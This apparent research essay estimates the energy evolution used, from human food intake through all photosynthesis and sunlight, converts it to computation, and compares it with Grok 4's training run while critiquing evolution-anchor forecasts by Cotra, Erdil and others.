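A child does not work out language or arithmetic alone, so one could also charge a share of the energy that earlier generations used while developing them. The upper limit is the food energy of every human who has ever lived. Demographers usually put the number of people ever born at a little over 100 billion. Life expectancy at birth was low for most of history because so many children died young, and 30 years is a reasonable average. The total is then:

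10¹¹ people × 30 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 100 W ≈ 10²² J

The average lifespan is the least certain input. Some demographers suggest that life expectancy was only about 10 years for much of prehistory. If the average were that low for everyone, the total would fall to 3 × 10²¹ J. Counting only the energy used by brains would divide either total by five.

Human bodies have used a total of 10²² J of food energy, which equals about nine million training runs the size of Grok 4's. That is only about 16 years of the world's energy supply at the 2021 rate, because people now use much more energy outside their bodies than inside them. All the photosynthesis since life began captured at least 10³⁰ J, a hundred million times as much as human bodies have used.

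## How much solar energy went into evolution

Sunlight powered almost all of evolution, but most of the light that reached Earth never entered a living thing. Over the history of life, Earth received about 2 × 10³⁴ J of sunlight. Photosynthesis stored roughly 5 × 10³⁰ J of it, or one part in several thousand. The organisms in the direct line of human descent may have used less than 10²¹ J. Any of these figures could reasonably count as the energy that went into human evolution, and the largest is about thirteen orders of magnitude above the smallest.

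### From sunlight to stored energy

The Sun delivers about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W to Earth, according to *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025). NASA Earth Observatory's *Earth's Energy Budget* gives the same flow as an average of 340 W per square metre of Earth's surface. Clouds, airborne particles and bright ground reflect 29% of this back to space, the atmosphere absorbs 23%, and the surface absorbs the remaining 48%, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ W.

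Photosynthesis stores far less. Lloyd and Reilly put it at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ W, on the assumption that plants and microbes capture 1 to 3% of the light available to them. The amount of carbon that living things take up offers a way to check this. It comes to about 200 billion tonnes a year, according to the earth scientist Peter Crockford, in *How much life has ever existed on Earth?* Each gram of carbon in a carbohydrate such as sugar carries about 40,000 J of chemical energy, a conversion given by Kleidon (2022), in *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* The yearly total is then:

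2 × 10¹⁷ grams × 40,000 J per gram = 8 × 10²¹ J

That averages 2.5 × 10¹⁴ W, which is near the bottom of Lloyd and Reilly's range and 0.3% of the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs.

Photosynthesis on land has a median efficiency of 0.78%, far below what its chemistry allows. In *What limits photosynthesis?*, Kleidon (2020) explains that a plant needs at least eight photons, or particles of light, to fix one atom of carbon. For 12 grams of carbon, those photons carry about 1.4 million J, and the resulting carbohydrate holds 470,000 J, or 34% of that energy. Only about 55% of sunlight comes in wavelengths that plants can use, which lowers the maximum efficiency to about 18%.

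Kleidon attributes the shortfall to the supply of air and water. Leaves take in carbon dioxide and lose water vapour through the same small pores, losing about a kilogram of water for every two grams of carbon they take in. Sunlight warms the ground and makes air rise, and the resulting circulation carries moisture away and brings fresh carbon dioxide down to the leaves. Thermodynamics limits the rate of this exchange, and in dry regions plants run out of water before they reach that limit. Most of the sunlight that plants fail to store would therefore have warmed the planet with or without life. It kept the oceans liquid, which life needed, but it is hard to count as energy that evolution used.

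Plants also burn part of the energy they store to keep themselves alive. Gross primary production is all the energy that photosynthesis stores. Net primary production is what remains after the plants' own use, and it is the energy available to everything that eats or decomposes plants. Kleidon estimates that land plants burn about half of their gross production.

Heat from Earth's interior is the other possible source of energy, but leaving out geological energy makes almost no difference to the total. Lloyd and Reilly put the heat flow at 5 × 10¹³ W, about a fifth of what photosynthesis stores today. Nearly all of it seeps out through rock without driving any chemistry that living things can use. Before oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved, life depended on scarce supplies of substances such as hydrogen and dissolved iron. Ward, Rasmussen and Fischer (2018), in *Primary Productivity was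 Limited by Electron Donors*, estimate that life was then about a thousand times less productive than it is now.

### Adding up the history of life

The Sun has brightened steadily since life began. Fusion in its core turns hydrogen into helium, which makes the core contract and heat up, and the hotter core releases energy faster. Feulner (2012), in *The faint young Sun problem*, gives a simple approximation for the Sun's output *t* billion years ago:

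output = today's output ÷ (1 + 0.4 × *t* / 4.57)

The 4.57 is the Sun's age in billions of years. Crockford dates the first cells to at least 3.8 billion years ago, when by this formula the Sun gave off 75% of its present light. The average since then is 86%. The total that reached Earth is:

0.86 × 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W × 3.8 × 10⁹ years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁴ J

If the share that the surface absorbs has stayed at 48%, about 8.5 × 10³³ J of this got that far.

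The young Sun was so dim that the early oceans should have been frozen, but ripple marks and mud cracks in ancient rocks are evidence of liquid water. One proposed explanation is that the young Sun was brighter than the standard theory predicts, which would raise the total for sunlight. *Constraints on the Early Luminosity History of the Sun* (2024) tested this idea with models that include the Sun's rotation and the mass it loses. In these models, the Sun's output during the Archean, the eon that ended 2.5 billion years ago, differed from the standard prediction by at most 0.5%. A difference that small does not explain the liquid oceans, and it would barely change the total.

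The total for photosynthesis is much less certain, because geologists have to infer it from chemical traces in rocks. One trace is a faint signature in the oxygen of sulfate minerals from old salt deposits. Reactions driven by sunlight high in the atmosphere give oxygen gas an unusual mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses), and photosynthesis dilutes this signature by adding oxygen that lacks it. The minerals took up some oxygen from the air of their time, so for a given amount of carbon dioxide in the air, a weaker signature means there was more photosynthesis.

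Crockford, Hayles and colleagues, in *Triple oxygen isotope evidence for limited mid-Proterozoic primary productivity*, applied this method to a period more than a billion years ago and found that gross production was between 6 and 41% of its level before human influence. The range is wide because the result depends on how much oxygen and carbon dioxide the air held, and neither amount is well known. Planavsky, Fakhraee and colleagues (2022), in *On Carbon Burial and Net Primary Production Through Earth's History*, instead modelled how much dead organic matter reacted with oxygen. They too describe the result as a rough estimate.

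We can roughly estimate the total from these findings by assuming that gross production ran at today's rate for the last 400 million years, at 6 to 41% of that rate for the 2 billion years before, and at 0.1% of it for the first 1.4 billion years.

| Period | Length in years | Joules per year | Total in joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since plants spread on land | 4 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ |
| After oxygen-releasing photosynthesis became widespread | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.5 to 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.0 to 6.6 × 10³⁰ |
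| Earlier life | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10²⁸ |

The total is 4 to 10 × 10³⁰ J. The middle row is the weakest part because it applies evidence from one period to a span of 2 billion years.

In 2023, Crockford and researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science and Smith College published a fuller estimate in *Current Biology*. They combined all the earlier estimates of ancient production they could find and concluded that living things have fixed about 100 quintillion (10²⁰) tonnes of carbon since life began. At 40,000 J per gram, that is 4 × 10³⁰ J, the bottom of the range above. At today's rate, photosynthesis would fix as much in about 500 million years.

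The census also allows for a total ten times as large, or 4 × 10³¹ J. Spread over 3.8 billion years, that would average about 260 billion tonnes of carbon a year, more than living things fix now. This is hard to believe, given the isotope evidence for a much less productive past. Multiplying Lloyd and Reilly's range for photosynthesis by their 4 billion years of life gives a range that extends even higher, from 10³¹ to 10³² J, because this applies today's rate to the whole period.

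### Winfield's upper bound

Winfield had calculated a similar total nine years before the census. For the 390 million years since plants colonised the land, Winfield assumed that photosynthesis captured 3,000 exajoules (EJ, each 10¹⁸ J) a year. For the 3 billion years before that, Winfield assumed half as much, all from the sea, because land and sea contribute about equally today.

3,000 EJ × 390 million years = 1.2 × 10³⁰ J

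1,500 EJ × 3 billion years = 4.5 × 10³⁰ J

The sum is 5.7 × 10³⁰ J, well within the range of 4 to 10 × 10³⁰ J. Some of that agreement is luck, because two likely errors partly cancel. Winfield's modern rate is probably too low, since Kleidon's estimate of net production on land alone, 112 trillion watts or 3,500 EJ a year, exceeds Winfield's figure for land and sea together. The ancient rate is probably too high, since it covers hundreds of millions of years in which life may have been a thousand times less productive than today. These errors also distort how much of the total falls in each period. By Winfield's numbers, land plants account for only about a tenth of all the energy ever captured. In Crockford's census, they probably contributed more than any other group, though cyanobacteria, the microbes that first released oxygen in quantity, could also have contributed the most.

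The two totals may also measure different things. Winfield's source describes energy captured in biomass, which normally means net production, while the census counts gross production. If the producers used half of the census total for their own upkeep, the remaining 2 × 10³⁰ J would be about a third of Winfield's total. A factor of three hardly matters for comparisons with AI, so 5.7 × 10³⁰ J is good enough as an estimate for all photosynthesis.

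A little of the energy stored in oil and gas deposits has gone into AI. According to Epoch AI, xAI's data centre appears to have run mainly on natural gas turbines while it trained Grok 4.

### Counting only human ancestors

Winfield's lower bound, which counts only human ancestors, follows their line back through seven stages, from hominids to single-celled life, based on the common ancestors in Richard Dawkins's book *The Ancestor's Tale*. For each stage, Winfield estimated how much energy one individual used per day, how old it was when it reproduced, how long the stage lasted and how many individuals were alive at once. The energy for a stage is then:

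energy per individual up to reproduction × number of generations × population

For mammals, Winfield assumed that each individual used a million joules a day and reproduced at 73 days, for a total of 7.3 × 10⁷ J. For a population of 10,000 over 150 million years, or 750 million generations, that comes to 5.5 × 10²⁰ J, or about 550 EJ, but Winfield's table lists 5,475 EJ. All seven rows of the table are ten times too large, as if an exajoule were 10¹⁴ kilojoules instead of 10¹⁵. Winfield's inputs give a lower bound of about 790 EJ (7.9 × 10²⁰ J), a tenth of the published 8,000 EJ. The correction widens the gap between the lower and upper bounds from nearly nine orders of magnitude to nearly ten.

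The age at reproduction doesn't affect the result. Animals that breed twice as late use twice as much energy per generation, but the stage then has half as many generations. The energy in each row is therefore the power one individual uses, multiplied by the population and the length of the stage.

| Stage | Watts per individual | Population | Millions of years | Energy in joules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
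| Hominids | 98 | 1,000 | 6 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2% |
| Primates | 46 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4% |
| Mammals | 12 | 10,000 | 150 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 69% |
| Land vertebrates | 1.2 | 10,000 | 200 | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9% |
| Sea vertebrates | 1.2 | 10,000 | 200 | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9% |
| Multi-celled organisms | 0.12 | 100,000 | 100 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 5% |
| Single-celled organisms | 0.0000012 | 100 million | 3,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1% |

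Mammals account for more than two-thirds of the total, and their row looks doubtful. It combines an intake of a million joules a day, roughly what a house cat eats, with breeding at 73 days, which is more typical of a mouse. A mouse eats about a twentieth as much as a cat, and mammals were closer in size to mice than to cats for most of their history. With a mouse's intake, the mammal stage would fall to 2.7 × 10¹⁹ J and the whole lower bound to 2.7 × 10²⁰ J.

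The population sizes could be wrong by much more, and in the other direction. Winfield says they are little more than guesses. A population that is too small would lack genetic diversity, while a very large one would make no sense if the animals could reach only a limited group of mates. But occasional migrants can carry a useful gene from one local group to the next, so the relevant population may be the whole species.

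Ten thousand is very few for a species of small mammal. *The limits to population density in birds and mammals* calculates how many herbivores a tropical forest could feed if one species ate everything that grew above ground. The forest's plants store 37.8 million J per square metre each year, 63% of it above ground, and the animals absorb only about 15% of what they eat. This leaves them 3.6 million J per square metre. One of Winfield's mammals uses 365 million J a year and would need about 100 square metres, so all 10,000 could live on one square kilometre. Real animals share their food with other species and live much further apart, but many species range over thousands of square kilometres. If the ancestral mammals numbered 10 million instead of 10,000, the lower bound would rise about 700-fold, to 5.5 × 10²³ J.

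The hominid row has the same weakness, since it assumes that only a thousand individuals were alive at any time during the last six million years. Everyone who has ever lived consumed about 10²² J of food energy in total, which is 13 times Winfield's whole corrected lower bound. Most of those people lived in the past 10,000 years, too late to count towards the evolution of the human brain, but the comparison shows how quickly the total grows with the population.

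For single-celled life, Winfield's two main inputs are both far from any plausible value. Winfield assumes a population of 100 million, about the number of bacteria in half a cup of seawater, and an energy use of 0.1 J a day per cell. Crockford estimates that 10³⁰ cells are alive today. If each used 0.1 J a day, they would need about five billion times as much energy as photosynthesis stores. The population is too small and the energy per cell is too large, so the errors offset each other to an unknown extent.

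The boundary of the ancestral population of microbes is also unclear. Bacteria can pass genes to cells that are not their offspring, so a gene that humans carry today may have come from a cell outside any single line of descent. Counting all the microbes that could have contributed genes would add a large part of the energy that life captured over 3 billion years, bringing the lower bound close to the upper one.

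### Animals only

Only animals have nervous systems, so counting the energy used by all animals is a natural compromise between counting only humans' direct ancestors and counting all life. *Life's Energy and Information* gives a method for calculating the share of an ecosystem's energy that a group of animals uses. The method multiplies the number of individuals of each species per square metre by the power each individual uses, adds the results for all the species, and divides the total by primary production. Nobody can count past animals, so an estimate for all of evolution has to start from primary production instead.

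Net primary production today is about 4 × 10²¹ J a year, assuming that producers in the sea, like plants on land, burn half the energy they store. Land herbivores absorb roughly 15% of the plants they eat, and most of the rest passes to microbes as dung. Even if they ate every plant, they could use only about 15% of net production on land. Carnivores do not raise this limit, because they live on energy that herbivores have already absorbed. In practice, most plant matter on land dies uneaten and rots. In the sea, tiny drifting animals eat a larger share of what grows and digest it better.

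A share of 1 to 10% is a reasonable guess for land and sea together. Animals have existed for about 600 million years, so they have used:

4 × 10²¹ J per year × 6 × 10⁸ years × (0.01 to 0.1) ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ J

This estimate may be somewhat high, since it applies today's production to the 200 million years before plants spread on land. *Life's Energy and Information* explains that larger animals consume a smaller share of the energy, so small animals probably used most of it. A budget limited to animals with large brains would be much smaller.

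### How many training runs

The table below divides each budget by 1.1 × 10¹⁵ J, the energy that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's final training run.

| What counts | Energy in joules | Number of Grok 4 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ancestors (Winfield, corrected) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 700,000 |
| Direct ancestors (Winfield, as published) | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 7 million |
| All animals | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ |
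| All photosynthesis (Crockford's census) | 4 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| All photosynthesis (Winfield) | 5.7 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sunlight absorbed at the surface | 8.5 × 10³³ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.8 × 10³⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Uncertainty about Grok 4's training energy hardly affects these comparisons. Including xAI's experiments and failed runs might divide every number in the last column by 4 to 11, while counting all photosynthesis rather than only our ancestors' energy use changes the answer by a factor of seven billion.

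More accurate measurements would narrow the estimates in some rows, but we would still have to choose which row to use. The ancestors-only budget counts the energy the ancestors' bodies used, but not the rest of the energy in their food. If they all absorbed 15% of what they ate, as herbivores do, their food contained about 5 × 10²¹ J, nearly seven times what their bodies used. The plants they ate also needed soil, which microbes and fungi had helped to make.

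A larger omission is the energy captured by the organisms that produced Earth's oxygen. *Bioenergetics evolution* summarises the biologist Olivia Judson's division of life's history into five epochs, each named after a new source of energy: geochemical energy, sunlight, oxygen, flesh and fire. Organisms in one epoch often created the conditions for the next. Cyanobacteria are not human ancestors, so Winfield's lower bound excludes them. But they and their descendants inside plant cells produced the oxygen that animals breathe, and without it nothing could have supported an organ that needs as much energy as the human brain. A budget that also counted the organisms human evolution depended on would have to include much of the energy cyanobacteria captured over more than 2 billion years.

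Competitors and predators also helped to shape human ancestors. When predators become faster, the prey that survive tend to be faster or more alert, and their descendants put pressure on the predators in turn. Winfield leaves out lungfish and starfish after they branched off from the human line, and few people would object. The lower bound also excludes reptiles after their line split from that of mammals, which is harder to justify because dinosaurs hunted early mammals and occupied most of the niches for large animals for over 100 million years. Mammals might have evolved quite differently without them.

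The full total has the opposite problem, because it must include much energy that made no difference to humans. An algal bloom in a remote part of the ocean could probably have failed without changing primate evolution. Nobody can rerun the history of life with one group removed to find out which parts mattered. The same energy also produced every other species, and there is no biological rule for dividing it among them. Splitting it equally among the roughly ten million species alive today would give humans about 6 × 10²³ J, the energy of 500 million training runs. Including extinct species would make the human share far smaller.

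## Converting evolution's energy into computation

Published estimates of how much computation evolution performed range from about 10⁴¹ operations to more than 10⁵². They differ because people disagree about what counts as an operation and about how much of the energy reaching Earth to include.

Forecasters convert joules into FLOP so that they can compare the total with a training run on any hardware. A comparison in joules would go out of date as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI also argues for using computation because it is easier to measure than the quality of data or algorithms, and because a shortage of it seems to hold AI back. Many successful neural network designs were decades old before researchers had the computing power to make them competitive.

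The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with at least as great an impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of Cotra's assumptions, the evolution anchor, is that training TAI might take as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed during evolution.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before. Suppose a memory stores one bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box, where the left half stands for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, a piston pushes in from the right until the molecule must be in the left half. Squeezing the gas into half its volume takes work, and at a constant temperature all of that work leaves the box as heat. If the piston moves very slowly, the heat is:

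k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the result is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

This is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in the 1960s. It holds for any kind of memory. *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* gives the usual argument. Erasing a bit lowers the memory's entropy (roughly, its disorder). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, as heat. In *The Landauer Limit and Thermodynamics of Biological Systems*, Wolpert and Grochow also state the limit as the least entropy a system must expel.

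Most arithmetic erases bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping only a 16-bit answer turns 32 bits into 16, so it needs at least 16 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, or 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ J per FLOP at its theoretical best, which is 15 million times this minimum. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle avoid the minimum, but AI chips do not work this way.

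Some of the machinery in living cells comes much closer to the limit. A ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, adds one amino acid at a time from a choice of 20. Each choice takes 4.3 bits to specify, so the minimum energy is about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ J. The cell uses roughly four molecules of ATP, its standard fuel, for each amino acid, which is about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or 27 times the minimum. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) also puts this process about one order of magnitude above the limit.

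### Counting nervous systems

Cotra's estimate leaves energy out and multiplies three rough numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first is the time since animals with neurons appeared, about 600 million years or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds down. The second is the number of nematodes alive at any time, between 10²⁰ and 10²². Nematodes are tiny worms and among the most numerous animals on Earth. The third is a guess at how much computation one worm's nervous system performs. The laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so 10,000 FLOP/s allows slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.

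The estimate is based on worms because small animals have probably been abundant throughout evolutionary history. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 10²⁵, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of that history. Cotra calls the worm-like animals "ancestors", but the calculation includes every worm alive at a given time, and few if any of them have human descendants. The energy budget that best matches the calculation is therefore the one for all animals.

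Cotra did not investigate these inputs thoroughly and expects more research could easily improve them. Uncertainty about the worm population alone could move the total tenfold in either direction. The estimate also leaves out other small animals and the cells that came before true neurons. For the earliest animals, which had very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

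The energy figures from the previous section provide a check on the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP. A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 W gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that rate, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 2 × 10²⁷ J. All animals together have used roughly 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ J, so their nervous systems would account for 1 to 10% of it. That is plausible, since even an adult human's brain uses only about a fifth of the body's energy. But the check is weak because it assumes that a worm's neurons are as efficient as a person's.

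### Starting from sunlight

The researcher Ege Erdil approached the question from the opposite direction, asking what is the most computation Earth's energy could support. Erdil outlines the method in a forum post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) give the individual steps in a review, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

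The calculation starts with the 4 × 10²⁴ J that Earth absorbs from the Sun and radiates back into space each year. Erdil divides this by the Landauer limit at 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of outer space. The limit is proportional to temperature, so at 3 kelvins it is only 3 × 10⁻²³ J per bit. A year's energy could therefore erase about 10⁴⁷ bits. Erdil then reduces this number in four steps.

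| Step | Divide by | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 10⁴⁷ bit erasures |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins | 100 | 10⁴⁵ bit erasures |
| One FLOP takes many erasures | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁴² to 10⁴³ FLOP |
| Real systems are far less efficient than the limit | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10³⁷ to 10³⁹ FLOP |
| Most of the energy does nothing for evolution | 100 to 1,000 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP |

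The last row comes to between 10⁴³ and 10⁴⁶ FLOP over a billion years. Erdil chooses 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ in total, which is towards the top of the range and consistent with Erdil's aim of giving a safe upper bound.

The result is 10,000 times Cotra's, even though the two calculations imply similar energy use per FLOP. The second and third reductions together imply that a FLOP uses 10⁶ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 W uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J per FLOP, or 7 million times the limit, which is within that range.

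The two estimates differ in how much of Earth's energy they count. Erdil's last reduction leaves 0.1 to 1% of what Earth absorbs, and photosynthesis today stores about 0.2%, so in effect the calculation treats all life as a computer. If animal nervous systems used 2 × 10²⁷ J in total, they used only about one part in two million of the energy Earth absorbed in a billion years. Erdil's share is 2,000 to 20,000 times larger, which accounts for the gap between 10⁴⁵ and 10⁴¹.

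### Using the human body as the converter

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's bound by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a person. They reasoned that a human converts energy into computation more efficiently than the average joule of sunlight does, since most sunlight processes no information at all. Applying human efficiency to all of the energy should therefore give an upper bound. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, uses the same formula in each case:

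FLOP = energy available ÷ energy per FLOP

The brain version divides the brain's power by its FLOP/s. The caloric version replaces the brain's power with the whole body's food energy use, which raises the energy per FLOP about fivefold. The Landauer version was also reworked.

| Energy per FLOP based on | Lower estimate | Best guess | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
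| Whole body | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10³⁷ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Brain | 2 × 10³⁶ | 9 × 10³⁷ | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |

The estimates for the body and brain seem to contain an error, so the upper ones may not independently support Cotra's 10⁴¹, though they are close to it. At 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the best guess for the brain corresponds to only 1.7 × 10²⁴ J, and the best guess for the body, at 2,000 kilocalories a day, gives the same figure. That is less than half the energy Earth absorbs in a year, but Ahuja and Schmidt describe their method as converting the energy of the past billion years.

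The most likely explanation is that the model used one year's energy and never multiplied it by a billion. The upper estimate in the Landauer row supports this, because it is close to Erdil's starting point of 10⁴⁷ erasures per year. Multiplying by a billion would raise the best guesses to about 2 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP for the body and 9 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP for the brain. Both exceed Erdil's 10⁴⁵ because the method does not account for sunlight that living things never captured. The agreement with Cotra is therefore probably a coincidence.

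Ahuja and Schmidt warned, for other reasons, that converting evolution's energy into FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed". They published their summary as an unpolished draft.

### Counting chemical bonds

Cotra and Erdil both estimate evolution's computation in FLOP. Lloyd and Reilly instead count every useful chemical change in a living thing as an operation, which they call a bio-op. Examples include making or breaking a bond between atoms, absorbing a particle of light, and releasing a signalling molecule at a synapse.

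A covalent bond, the strong kind that holds molecules together, has an energy of 1 to 3 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J). Hydrogen bonds, the weaker kind that hold the two strands of DNA together, have about a tenth as much. Dividing the estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ W for photosynthesis by these energies gives 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops per second, or 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² over 4 billion years. Winfield's lower total for photosynthesis, 5.7 × 10³⁰ J, would give 4 × 10⁴⁹ at one electronvolt per operation.

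Lloyd and Reilly wrote in response to Philip Kurian's 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*. By their account, Kurian's lower bound counts flashes of light that molecules emit together from protein fibres inside cells. It is about ten orders of magnitude below their own total, or roughly 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴². Kurian's upper bound, about 10⁶⁰, assumes that life converts its entire mass into energy by Einstein's E = mc² and uses all of it for computation, which no organism could do. The lower bound happens to fall near Cotra's figure, but it counts light from protein fibres rather than the activity of neurons.

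To show how the definition of an operation affects the count, the table below converts the same amount of energy, Winfield's total for all photosynthesis, into four kinds of operation.

| Operation | Joules per operation | Number in 5.7 × 10³⁰ J |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP in Grok 4's training run | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁴² |
| FLOP in a brain (10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 20 W) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Chemical bond of one electronvolt | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁴⁹ |
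| Bit erased at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁵¹ |

The figure in the bottom row is nearly a billion times the one in the top row, although both start from the same sunlight. Estimates for a single brain also depend on what counts as an operation. According to Lloyd and Reilly, a brain performs a few trillion (10¹²) operations per second if we count only the information in neurons' firing patterns. Counting each firing of a neuron or synapse gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, and counting each signalling molecule gives 10¹⁹.

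Lloyd and Reilly also conclude that one human body performs as many operations as all the world's computers, 10²⁰ to 10²² per second in both cases. Their figure for the body is about 16 times what their inputs imply. They assume that the body uses 100 W, that 1 to 10% of this goes into bio-ops, and that each bio-op takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, which gives 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ per second. Their figure for computers looks too low. In early 2025, the chips at xAI's Colossus 1 alone could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and each FLOP involves many of the simpler logical operations that Lloyd and Reilly count.

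Lloyd and Reilly make a larger error in another comparison. They write that US data centres use about half a terawatt (5 × 10¹¹ W), ten times what Americans consume as food. They cite the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, in which Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. That is an average of 20 GW, one twenty-fifth of half a terawatt. Data centres accounted for 4.4% of US electricity use, which averaged about 460 GW in total, so Lloyd and Reilly's figure roughly matches the electricity use of the whole country.

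The updated *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of 22 GW. That is less than the energy in the food Americans ate, which comes to 34 GW for about 340 million people at 100 W each. The report forecasts that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW, which would be about twice the food figure.

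### Brains and chips

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 W is about 110 times as efficient as Grok 4's training run, which achieved roughly 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. This comparison depends almost entirely on Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One way to reach that estimate is to count the signals arriving at synapses. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which Cotra cites, a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal 0.1 to 2 times per second. That gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ events per second. At one FLOP per event, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is near the top of the range, but a more detailed model of a synapse would need many FLOP per event.

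According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the estimates in Carlsmith's report run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

| Assumed FLOP/s of a brain | FLOP per joule at 20 W | Compared with Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁰ | One-ninth as efficient |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 110 times as efficient |
| 7 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 800 million times as efficient |

The highest figure matches the number of bits that 20 W could erase per second at the Landauer limit. It would apply only if the brain were as efficient as physics allows and each erasure were equivalent to a whole FLOP, so the true value is almost certainly far lower. The brain and Grok 4's training run would be equally energy-efficient if the brain performed 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is only about a hundred times lower than Cotra's estimate. Below that rate, the data centre would be more efficient.

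The brain does not perform floating-point arithmetic at anything like these rates. A person might take a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers on paper, during which a 20 W brain uses 1,200 J. An H100 uses less than a trillionth of a joule per multiplication. Carlsmith asks how much computing power a machine would need to do what a brain does, and the answer depends on how well programmers could write the software. A better algorithm for recognising faces, for example, would lower the FLOP/s needed to match a brain at that task.

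Whether life is an efficient computer also depends on which operations are counted. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, describes the biosphere as orders of magnitude more efficient than supercomputers, based on its total computation divided by the sunlight that reaches Earth. Measured in Lloyd and Reilly's bio-ops, life performs 6 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule of sunlight, at least 10,000 times the FLOP per joule of Grok 4's training run. If only animal nervous systems count, Cotra's estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s gives 6 × 10⁷ FLOP per joule of sunlight, about 1/8,000 of Grok 4's figure.

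A single transistor switching on or off is a fairer match for a chemical bond. A commenter on Erdil's post gives figures for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card with 76 billion transistors that runs at 2.2 billion cycles per second on 450 W. If every transistor switched once per cycle, the card would perform 3.7 × 10¹⁷ switches per joule, which is within the biosphere's range. Far fewer transistors switch in practice, so this is an upper limit. Even so, most of life's apparent advantage over chips comes from comparing tiny chemical steps with whole multiplications.

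### Repeating the computation on AI hardware

Performing 10⁴¹ FLOP with the efficiency of Grok 4's training run would take:

10⁴¹ FLOP ÷ 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁹ J

This equals the energy of 200 trillion such training runs, or about 360 million years of the world's energy supply at the 2021 rate. It is also slightly more than the highest estimate of the energy all animals have ever used. Simulating the animals' environment would add to the total. Grok 4's true efficiency may have been 2 or 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, in which case the energy would be up to twice as high.

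Grok 4's own 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cover just 50 seconds of the nervous-system activity in Cotra's estimate.

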